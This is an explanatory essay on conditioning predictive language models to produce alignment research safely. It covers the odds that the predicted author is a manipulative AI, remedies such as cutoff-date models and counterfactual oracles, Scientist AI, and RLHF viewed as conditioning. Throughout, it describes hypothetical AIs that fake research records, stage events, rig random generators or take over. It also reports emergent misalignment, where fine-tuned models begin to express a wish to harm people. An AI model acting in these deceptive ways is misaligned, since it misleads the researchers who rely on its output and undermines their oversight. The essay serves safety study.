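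Human readers sometimes draw the opposite conclusion and take high quality as a sign of a human author. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers of Japanese haiku could barely tell human poems from those by several of the AI models tested. Readers' impressions of a poem, such as how much they liked it, were much better at predicting whether they thought it was human than whether they were right. A language model could have learned the same association between good writing and human authors from its training data.

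None of these studies varied quality while keeping style fixed. A researcher could do this by having one person rewrite proofs of increasing difficulty in the same style. If the model's estimated probability that the author is an AI rose with difficulty, that would support the argument's first step.

### The odds of a manipulative AI

How much an unlikely condition raises the risk follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

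odds of a manipulative AI after the condition = odds before × p / x

Here x is the condition's natural probability, which is its chance of coming true without a manipulative AI, and p is the chance that such an AI would make it come true. The table uses a prior of 1 in 1,000 that such an AI exists in the predicted world.

| Natural probability of the condition | If the AI would surely satisfy it | If the AI would satisfy it 1% of the time |
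|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

If a manipulative AI would be certain to satisfy the condition, the risk that the predicted author is an AI reaches 50% when the probability of the condition being met naturally is about equal to the prior probability of such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a floor on how unlikely a safe condition can be, since below it a manipulative AI is the more likely explanation. If the AI would satisfy the condition only 1% of the time, the floor is 100 times lower. Adding conditions about the future can't help, because an AI that already exists and can fake any record would satisfy those too.

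The user may not know where the floor is, because it depends on the model's beliefs. Uncertainty about what other AI developers are doing could make the prior probability of an AI author quite high by the time such a capable model exists. The model may also assign the condition a much lower probability than the user does. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities first, but they expect this to be much harder for an altered present than for the future.

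A manipulative AI can also appear during the predicted period. If the chance of this were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years and 64% over 50, even if the user conditioned on nothing unusual. Asking for a solution within a year keeps this risk small but makes the condition less likely, which increases the risk that comes from conditioning on an unlikely outcome.

### Why an AI would fake alignment research

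*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), an essay by James Lucassen, suggests that an AI that already controls its world might stage a long program of fake alignment research to gain influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. People in those worlds may use a predictive model to obtain alignment research. If the model predicts the AI's world, they will read the fake research and perhaps build the AI. A thousand years of fake research would use only a small share of the resources of an AI with whole galaxies at its disposal.

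The AI might reason this way because it suspects it is inside a prediction. Lucassen also mentions the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent accepts a small loss in one outcome because its willingness to do so earns a reward in another. An AI that accepted this reasoning might stage the research even if it were certain its world was real.

A misaligned AI that hasn't taken over yet could have a simpler motive for publishing a false solution to alignment. People in its own world might give it more power if they thought alignment was solved. A model that predicted this publication would output the false solution to its user, even though the AI had never considered predictive models.

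Not every manipulative AI has to want to fake such a record, because p can include the chance that one does. If one in ten wanted to, and one in ten of those guessed which record the user would ask for, p would be 1%, as in the last column of the table. A commenter on Lucassen's essay proposed lowering p by choosing the condition at random, so that the AI would have to guess it.

Lucassen doubted that choosing the required event at random would help. In his example, four useful events are mutually exclusive, and each has a natural probability of 1/8. If the user requires one of them at random, the AI guesses correctly a quarter of the time, which is twice the natural probability, so the odds of manipulation double. If the user instead requires only that one of the four occur, the natural probability is 1/2 and the AI is certain to satisfy the condition, so the odds also double. Choosing at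 random was therefore no better than using the weaker condition. The commenter accepted this explanation, but Lucassen had called it a hunch and wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up the idea, because choosing at random might still help in more complicated cases.

### Other explanations for the same record

The comments on *Conditioning Generative Models* include a dispute about whether a model would favor manipulative worlds. Jermyn had imagined a world where alignment researchers don't use predictive models because a powerful religion distrusts computers. One commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over that world a few years earlier and was staging strange events so that people elsewhere would predict them.

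The commenter based this on the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that gives higher probability to histories that shorter computer programs can generate. Some researchers consider this prior malign, because a short program might produce a universe whose inhabitants manipulate predictions. The reply was that a language model learns its prior from its training data, and there is no evident reason it would favor short descriptions. Another question in the reply was why a scheming AI would be a better explanation than people doing something odd.

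This is a good answer to the argument from the Solomonoff prior, but the odds calculation doesn't depend on that prior. It only requires that the model assign some probability to manipulative AIs, and a much lower probability to the condition being met without one. Text about deceptive AI is common enough that a model could learn such a probability for manipulative AIs from its data. Its size would have to be measured, and Lucassen lists whether anyone can do that safely as an open question.

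When conditioned on an implausibly good paper dated today, the model may also infer a harmless past in which alignment research went faster. Hubinger and colleagues think this could limit how strange its predictions become. Suppose such a past has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and produces the paper half the time. The natural probability of the paper is then at least 1 in 2,000, even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance given our actual history. With the same prior for a manipulative AI as before, the risk falls from 99.9% to 67%.

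The risk that the predicted author is a manipulative AI is still high, and the user's prompt can increase it. If the prompt includes documents showing how little progress researchers had made by last month, it rules out the harmless explanation that they had made enough progress to write the text themselves. A manipulative AI remains possible because it could have hidden its work until now.

### Presenting future research as present fact

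A user who needs more than five years of research might try to get it in stages. The model predicts the next five years, the user puts the results into a new prompt as if they existed today, and the model predicts five more. Each prediction covers only a short period, so a manipulative AI has little time to appear.

Five years of research don't normally appear overnight, so although the first request requires nothing unusual, the second includes a very unlikely event, and each further round adds another. Suppose each round of imported research has a natural probability of 1 in 100, given the rounds before it. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the risk is 9% after one import, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. Two imports yield 15 years of research in total. Asking for all 15 years at once would carry a risk of only 26%, assuming a 2% annual chance of a manipulative AI appearing.

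Hubinger and colleagues think this increase has a limit, because the model will eventually conclude that a predictive model like itself produced the imported research. This conclusion would be correct, but the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned. Training the model on its own predicted research has a similar effect, because it gives the model direct evidence that AIs write such texts. Users can still read the first five years of research themselves and use what they learn to ask better questions.

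### Lucassen's comparison

A prediction may be worth using even when the risk of manipulation is high, because the alternatives may be worse. Lucassen compares predicting a world in which a plan has succeeded with carrying out the plan in reality. Let n be the prior probability that the predicted world is natural, meaning that it contains no manipulative AI. Let c be the probability that the plan succeeds in a natural world, which is also the probability that a natural world meets the condition.

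A natural world in which the plan succeeds has probability nc. A manipulative world has probability 1 − n and always appears to meet the condition. Bayes' rule therefore gives the chance that the prediction is natural:

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. Prediction is the better choice if nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c. Dividing both sides by c and multiplying by the denominator gives n > nc + 1 − n, which simplifies to

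c < 2 − 1/n

At n = 0.9, prediction is better for any plan with less than an 89% chance of success. At n = 0.5 or below, it is never better.

| Prior that the predicted world is natural (n) | Chance that the plan works (c) | Success by prediction | Success by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9% | 10% |

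If n is 0.999 and a plan works one time in 10,000, the author is far more likely to be a manipulative AI, but prediction still succeeds about 900 times as often as acting. In 2022, Lucassen thought that n was probably high and most plans were poor, which favored prediction. He added that newer training data might lower n to below one half.

When a plan has several steps, the user can predict them together, predict them separately, or carry out some and predict the rest. Suppose an easy step works 90% of the time, a hard step works 10% of the time, and n is 0.9. Predicting both steps together succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 42% for predicting them separately and 43% for carrying out the easy step and predicting the hard one. Predicting them together is best here because the condition removes worlds where the easy step failed, at little extra risk. If each step had only a 1% chance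 of working, predicting them separately would succeed 0.7% of the time and predicting them together only 0.09%, because the joint condition's probability would be far below the floor.

The comparison depends on strong assumptions:

- The model is as capable as the task requires and remains accurate under unusual conditions.
- It only tries to predict, and it assumes that people in the predicted world never read the output of a copy of itself.
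- No manipulative AI exists in the real world yet.
- A manipulative AI knows that people use such predictions, would satisfy any condition they set, and succeeds in manipulating whoever reads its text.
- A natural prediction yields a solution that people can use.
- A failed plan is as bad as a manipulated prediction.

A natural prediction could easily be useless, because the predicted researchers may be wrong or the model may be unable to work out what they found. If a natural prediction is usable with probability u, prediction is better only when c < 1 + u − 1/n. With n = 0.9, the threshold for c falls from 89% when u = 1 to 39% when u = 0.5. When u = 0.1, prediction is never better.

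The assumption that manipulation always succeeds is doubtful for weaker models. A model that is no smarter than its users can't reproduce the plans of a superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the model only has to understand that such an AI could exist and might try to do harm. They compare it to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that person's advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. The model's output would therefore be untrustworthy, but reading it once wouldn't necessarily be fatal. A weaker model is also less likely to produce a genuine solution, so u would probably be low too.

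### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more general objection. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, predicting that future is probably safe, but the future would probably have gone well anyway. If they are likely to exist, the prediction is dangerous. Unless this problem can be avoided, predictive models would not lower the overall risk.

The objection is convincing when a user predicts a distant future without adding any other condition. If a manipulative AI has a 2% chance of appearing each year, only 36% of predictions 50 years ahead would be natural, which is exactly the chance that the real world goes those 50 years without one. Lucassen's formula gives the same answer, because the chance of success equals n when c is 1.

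The objection is weaker over short periods, when alignment mostly remains unsolved because researchers haven't finished. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the world five years from now contains a manipulative AI, and a 2% chance that, without one, researchers solve alignment by then. Requiring a published solution excludes the many worlds where people are still working on it. This raises the chance of a genuine solution from 2% in the real future to 28% in the predicted one.

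Whether a 28% chance of a genuine solution is good enough depends on what the user would do otherwise. Researchers who fail within five years can keep working, but a manipulated prediction may end their chances. Lucassen's rule is never to use a condition whose natural probability is below the odds of a manipulative AI times the odds of success by other means. If continued research has a 30% chance of eventually succeeding, the lowest acceptable probability is (0.05/0.95) × (0.3/0.7), or 2.3%, so the user shouldn't ask for the prediction. If continued research has a 10% chance, the minimum is 0.6% and the prediction is worth the risk. The answer also depends on p, the chance that a manipulative AI would fake a solution. If p is one in ten, the chance that the predicted solution is genuine rises from 28% to 79%.

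## Conditions meant to keep the predicted author human or safe

A prediction is safer if manipulative AIs are rarer in the predicted world, or if the people there have a better chance of doing the work themselves. Hubinger and colleagues discuss many remedies aimed at one or the other, mostly by adding conditions. Each added condition also makes the predicted world less likely, which raises the odds that a hidden AI arranged it.

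### Worlds where AI progress is slower

The user can describe a world where AI development has stalled. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown of supply chains, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or a severe solar flare. Jermyn suggests a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. US companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so a ban would set production back by a few years while new factories were built in the US. A ban wouldn't be very surprising, since the US has often adopted protectionist policies.

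Suppose a manipulative AI has a 2% chance of appearing each year, and a ban lowers this to 0.5%. Over ten years, the ban reduces the risk from 18% to 5%. Suppose also that the ban has a probability of 1 in 10 and, as before, the prior probability that a manipulative AI already exists is 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on the ban then adds about 1 percentage point, which brings the total risk to about 6%, so the condition is well worth including.

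More drastic events give human researchers more time, but conditioning on them carries a greater risk that the model will predict an AI staging the event. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. If the model gave such a war a probability of 1 in 200, and an existing AI would stage whatever the user asked for, this risk would be 17% before the survivors had done any research.

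The order of events in the predicted world also matters. Jermyn would start with a mild setback to AI, like a chip shortage, before adding larger changes, such as a new religion that values only human work and turns people away from AI research. A hidden AI is a plausible cause of such a sudden change in values, but less so if the shortage has already made advanced AI very unlikely.

### Many short runs in place of a long one

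Shortening the prediction reduces the risk without requiring any unusual event. If the risk is 2% for one year of predicted research, it is 18% for ten. Hubinger and colleagues suggest running many predictions in parallel, each on a different part of the problem, to make up for the lost depth. The runs have to stay separate because feeding one run's research into the next makes the predicted world much less likely.

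The user reads every output, and a single manipulated one could be enough to cause a disaster. If each run has an independent probability p of predicting a manipulative AI, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this is 10% for 10 runs and 63% for 100. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p runs.

The risk doesn't grow this way if only the user is uncertain. Suppose the model can infer from its data whether a manipulative AI would write the predicted research, and the user thinks there is a 1% chance that one would. Then either every run predicts such an AI or none does, so a hundred runs carry the same 1% risk as one.

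In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen expects models to be much less uncertain than their users about whether a manipulative AI exists, so most of the risk would be shared across runs. But such an AI could hide its traces from the internet. This would leave the model's average probability of such an AI unchanged but make the model less certain either way, so each run would carry a separate risk.

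Comparing several answers to the same question can reduce independent risks. If each of three runs has an independent 1% chance of being controlled by a manipulative AI, the chance that at least two are is 0.03%. This works only if a single malign answer can do no harm while the user compares them. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might, for example if the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computer it is running on.

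The acceptable risk of manipulation depends on how far behind alignment research is. In Lucassen's example, researchers expect human-level AI in 25 years and a solution to alignment in 35, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent and follow bell curves, alignment comes first only 8% of the time. Runs that saved ten years would raise this to 50%, so they would be worthwhile at any risk below 84%. If researchers expected to solve alignment in 15 years instead, it would come first 92% of the time without any runs, and saving ten years would justify a risk of only about 8%.

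### Predicting the past

Conditions about the future can't remove a manipulative AI that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider training a model only on text from before some date and having it predict no further than the present. A model whose data ended in 2010 would probably assign a low probability to a hidden superintelligence existing that year. The user could then ask what researchers would have discovered by now if thousands more of them had worked on alignment since 2010.

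The developer gives up all later data, and the user can set conditions only within a short period. The model might also treat its own existence as evidence about how the period turned out. It could then predict histories that always lead to its own creation, which would bring AI authors back into its predictions.

A developer could instead train the model on all the data and condition it on an account of a different past. This keeps the model capable, but as with the 2,000-year textbook, the model may treat the account as fiction or as a forgery by a deceptive AI.

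Several groups have built models with strict cutoff dates, mostly for research in history and economics. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a model of pre-1918 Polish. Recent cutoffs suit the proposal best, because the training data then cover computers and include some alignment research. But *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models with yearly cutoffs since 2000 have only 4 billion parameters. These models are probably far too weak for original research.

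Some of the larger models have much earlier training cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Given training data this old, an AI author is hardly a plausible explanation for any text, but neither model can be expected to know about alignment.

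Levine and colleagues measured how much an early cutoff reduces performance by training a second model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than this model on average, though it was similar on basic language and arithmetic tasks. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poorly transcribed scans. In controlled tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

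Talkie's developers also tested whether such models could go beyond their data by showing them a few Python programs and asking for new ones. The training data contained nothing about digital computers. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models did generalize, but these tasks are far simpler than research.

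### How well a cutoff holds

Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and gave some correct details of the Second World War, so its filter had missed some later text. Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model gave correct information about an event that was not in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

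| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller fine-tuning set | 20.5% | 0.3% |

These leaks are small, but the test may have missed other information from after the cutoffs, because the models also fail to recall many events from before them. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913. The library records gave the year each series started, so the filter let later volumes through.

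Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this made its behavior less true to the period, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. For a historian this is a problem of style, but for someone trying to exclude AI authors, the problem is that AI preferences and AI-written text have shaped the model. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built every answer from words in a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words, though Claude still wrote the instructions for their smaller fine-tuning set.

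Other developers screen modern examples. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) kept only examples that GPT-5 nano classified as timeless, such as math problems with no real people or dates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked conversations for information that would have been unavailable or irrelevant before 2000. Neither test would exclude an AI-written solution to a timeless math problem.

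### Removing AI text from the training data

A developer who wants recent data could remove only the texts that AIs wrote and keep human texts about AIs. The model might then learn that the process that collects its data leaves out AI text, and so predict human authors even in a world full of AIs.

Training a model only on human-written text requires a nearly perfect filter, because a single AI text that gets through contradicts the rule that AIs wrote none of the data. If AIs wrote 10% of a billion documents and a filter caught 99% of those, a million would remain. The best detector in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged 94% accuracy on prose. Even with a perfect filter, developers don't know how to control what a model infers about how its data was collected. Hubinger and colleagues' most serious objection is that a manipulative AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their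 text would pass any filter for AI writing.

Lucassen considers a different filter, which removes text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely to come into existence. This would lower the prior probability of such an AI directly, without describing an unusual world. The model would be less capable, however, and might no longer be able to do the research. The loss could be severe for alignment research, since much of the writing in that field is about such AIs. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest removing facts that make the user's condition implausible, but the model might learn to predict the filter instead of a changed world. Lucassen leaves open whether restricting what a model can believe carries the same risk as conditioning it.

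### Trusting the author or checking the work

The user can try to make the predicted AIs trustworthy instead of excluding them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a world where all the major laboratories build AI by a safer method. One candidate is whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. The user could also specify a world with more cooperation between laboratories or more thorough testing than the real one.

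This remedy requires a good idea of which methods are safe, and a user who had one could build the safe AI directly. The prediction is still useful if it adds something the real world lacks, such as the cooperation. Conditioning on an announcement that a method has worked is riskier. If the model gives the method some chance of working, the announcement raises that chance, but if the model gives it none, the announcement is evidence of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues see more value in the remedy as a backup, in case a condition meant to exclude AIs doesn't fully work.

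The user could also ask for something people are more likely to produce than a full alignment solution, such as advice on how to condition predictive models. This makes a human author more plausible, though the user still needs a reason to trust the answer. After developers had spent years building a predictive model, the predicted researchers might report that they found no safe way to use such models.

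Machine-checkable proofs would let the user accept work from an untrustworthy author, as in the interview with Alice. But people can formally state very little of what they want from a powerful AI. Even in mathematics, most of the main results that OpenAI released in October 2026 had no Lean version. The checker may also have flaws that a capable author could exploit, and a proof can carry other messages to any human who reads it. When they assess the other remedies, Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat reading a manipulative AI's predicted output as always fatal.

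### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can be dangerous even without a manipulative author, because people may act on it. The predicted world probably contains predictive models and people who consult them, so the model may have to predict the effects of its own output. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a model forecasts that share prices will fall, investors sell because of the forecast, and prices fall. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is accurate once people have responded to it.

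There may be several fixed points. Suppose prices fall 95% of the time after a forecast of a fall, and rise 60% of the time after a forecast of a rise. Either forecast is more likely to be right than wrong, but a model that gave the more accurate one would always forecast a fall, and its forecasts would cause most of the falls.

Training doesn't determine whether a model will seek accuracy by influencing what it predicts. The model's outputs had no effect on its training data, so training never rewarded it for considering such effects or for ignoring them. If the model does seek accuracy this way, it will favor futures that are easy to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Users would reject a plan with an openly terrible forecast, but rejecting such plans only favors predictable futures that look good. Even an unwelcome forecast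 can make itself come true. If a model predicts a market crash, for example, each investor who reads the forecast does better by selling.

One response is to condition on nobody reading the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition may lead the model to predict a world where a deceptive AI has already taken over. A counterfactual oracle avoids part of this problem. Its users commit to letting a random number generator decide whether they will read the output, then condition on the number that means they won't. The predicted world isn't strange, because the users made the same commitment in reality, and no AI can influence a truly random number.

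Conditioning on a random draw of "ignore" removes the direct effect of the output on its readers, provided that the model believes the draw was random. But the user can condition only on records of the draw, and an AI might have tampered with the generator. Suppose "ignore" comes up once in 1,000 draws, and the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI has rigged the generator to produce it. Conditioning on "ignore" then raises the probability of a rigged generator to about 9%. People in the predicted world may also take the improbable result as a sign that they are in a simulation and change their behavior.

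Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem. If another company's model predicts what this one would have written, and people act on that prediction, the output can affect the world even when the original is ignored. This can happen even if every AI involved is aligned, so excluding malign AIs isn't enough. They conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all, a stricter condition that also limits the remedy of predicting aligned AIs.

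Predicting the past helps here too, since an output can't change events that are already over. However, the model may choose its prediction as if it were choosing for all similar models, on the grounds that they will produce similar outputs. Hubinger and colleagues would ideally want a model that ignores every effect of its predictions, a property they call consequence-blindness. They doubt that anyone knows how to define all those effects or train a model to ignore them.

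The model may assign some probability to its training data having come from a simulation. No condition can rule this out, because whoever runs the simulation could produce any record the user asks for. Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling it out will probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal reasoning. The probability the model assigns to a simulation sets another limit on how unlikely a safe condition can be.

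### Asking for less

A user can also avoid these risks by making a smaller request. Asking for work beyond the model's ability makes an AI author more likely without making the work any better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing less and less likely conditions, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when it no longer improves. The list might begin with a typical researcher, continue with a leading one, and end with a large team of leading researchers working for five years.

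This requires a reliable measure of quality, which alignment research mostly lacks. A user who judges by appearance will go too far. A manipulative author would also try to make its work look better, so work that looks better could come from the author the user wants to avoid.

Hubinger and colleagues set an upper limit, which they call the "max human" level, at the best work that any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If the work is beyond anything a human society could conceivably do, the probability of a human author is close to zero, so an accurate model will almost certainly predict an AI author. No description of the author can fix this, because humans could not have produced the work.

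They therefore accept that conditioning can't keep AI safe at every level of ability. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will have useful abilities below this limit, and that people can use those abilities to align the next generation of models. Requests below the limit aren't guaranteed to be safe either. Chess programs can play at any level, so even a game that a strong human could have played may come from a machine. As AIs do more of the work that people do, the user needs other evidence that the predicted author is human, even for requests well below the limit.

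Insisting on human authors also creates practical problems. As AIs become better reasoners, asking for good step-by-step reasoning makes an AI author more likely, so the user has to make sure that the predicted author of every step is human. A model that predicts a human assistant will also claim to be human if asked. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite such claims, or predicting a human who pretends to be an AI, but these conditions are themselves unusual.

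### Asking whether a statement is true

The remedies so far assume that users can condition only on what a record shows. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want a model that can answer questions about the facts behind the record. Their proposal, Scientist AI, introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), treats the truth of a statement as a hidden cause of what people say and infers it from their statements.

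*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, a program rewrites most texts in the form "someone claimed x", with the source and date. It keeps the plain form "x" only for direct measurements, completed computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. The trained Predictor takes a question with some context and returns a probability.

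In the vault example where the guards quit, a model that predicts camera images would show a diamond, but an ideal Scientist AI would give only a 9% chance that the diamond is there. The Scientist AI would likewise treat an alignment textbook as a claim by some author, possibly a deceptive one, and estimate whether the textbook's method works. Since a user still needs a method to ask about, a second network, the Explainer, proposes statements such as proof sketches, and the Predictor estimates whether they are true.

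Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own outputs. Ordinary training on fixed text also gives no reward for steering the world, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that what such training produces would depend on how the model generalized.

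Bengio and colleagues answer this with a mathematical bound on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor, which is small under their assumptions. They argue that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, that very few possible Predictors make such errors, and that nothing in training favors those few. A guardrail also withholds any answer if the Predictor's own estimate of the probability of harm is too high. The bound doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

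The largest gap is in the rewriting step, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished algorithm. Writing "x" instead of "someone claimed x" doesn't ensure that the model treats x as a fact about the world. It might still estimate whether a well-informed person would assert x, and a deceptive author could exploit the difference between that and whether x is true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, not the wording alone.

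So far, the evidence for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the work, says in its summary *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. LawZero's *Research* describes the design and related experiments on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI.

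## Whether fine-tuned language models still act as predictors

The arguments about predicted authors concern models that predict text, called base models, but few people use these directly. Developers usually change a base model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In other cases it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

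The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is that a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still a predictor, and that the reward only imposes a condition on what it predicts. Users would then have to ask whose work a chatbot is predicting, as they would with a base model. If the hypothesis is wrong, RLHF may have produced something else, such as an agent with its own goals.

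### A reward as evidence

With the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one. The number β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible result of this training is

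π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the original probability of output x, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof rewrites the training objective as β log Z − β × KL(new model, π*). The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence in the second is zero if the new model equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best choice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run.

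The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(r(x)/β) in place of p(y given x). Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and wrongly 90% of the time, the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β is 0.5. The correct answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, and the wrong answer's is 0.9. The best model therefore answers correctly 0.74/1.64 = 45% of the time. This is the same update as learning of evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if the answer is correct as if it is wrong.

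A model that always gave the correct answer would receive the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The unchanged model scores 0.10, and the model that is correct 45% of the time scores 0.25. At β = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the best model is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

Without a KL penalty, the model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Adding the KL penalty turns the problem from reward maximization into conditioning.

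Developers can also choose the reward to match a particular condition. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that x has some property, then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and the formula is exactly Bayes' rule. Hubinger and colleagues suggest computing rewards this way from human estimates. Where that isn't possible, they suggest at least keeping the reward within fixed limits. If it always lies between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as before, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

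### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. A model can learn from a good output only if it produces that output during training. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion under the original model, a million samples from that model have about a 0.1% chance of including it, however high its reward. In the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues studied, Z is infinite and no best model exists.

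Trained models also visibly depart from the formula. If two answers were equally common before fine-tuning and earn the same reward, the best model under the formula still produces both equally often. Models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning often settle on one instead, which is called mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be a sign of other, less visible departures. They add that less variety could be good for safety, because base models sometimes write things that no human would.

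Developers don't always use an explicit penalty either. Some stop training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original, and the proof doesn't cover that. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but didn't improve true quality. They take this as a hint that the choice between a penalty and early stopping matters little in practice. This is weak evidence because the experiments measured reward, while the conditioning hypothesis is about how models generalize.

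Generalization is a larger gap, because the formula fixes only the probabilities of answers to the training prompts. Two networks that agree on all of those can still behave differently on other prompts. Rewarding helpfulness might produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The model could earn a high reward in training by predicting either a more beautiful world or someone who wants the rater's approval.

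They see some advantage in the Decision Transformer's approach, because the user specifies how much reward to aim for and so can avoid asking for more than the model can achieve. But the user can also easily ask for far more than that by accident.

### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects much of the evidence on how language models generalize from narrow training. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's user mostly interacts with this character.

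The best evidence for the view that fine-tuned models still act as predictors is emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the training rewarded that. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of character would slip security holes into someone's code. The broader misalignment didn't appear when the researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code. One would expect this from a Bayesian update, because the same code implies something different about the character when the user has asked for it.

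Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and most could still be used to steer the model after post-training.

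Marks and colleagues nevertheless think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is just conditioning. In one of their tests, a user says that a coin toss will decide whether the assistant solves a simple probability problem (heads) or writes a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model has to continue the user's message, which stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it regularly favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

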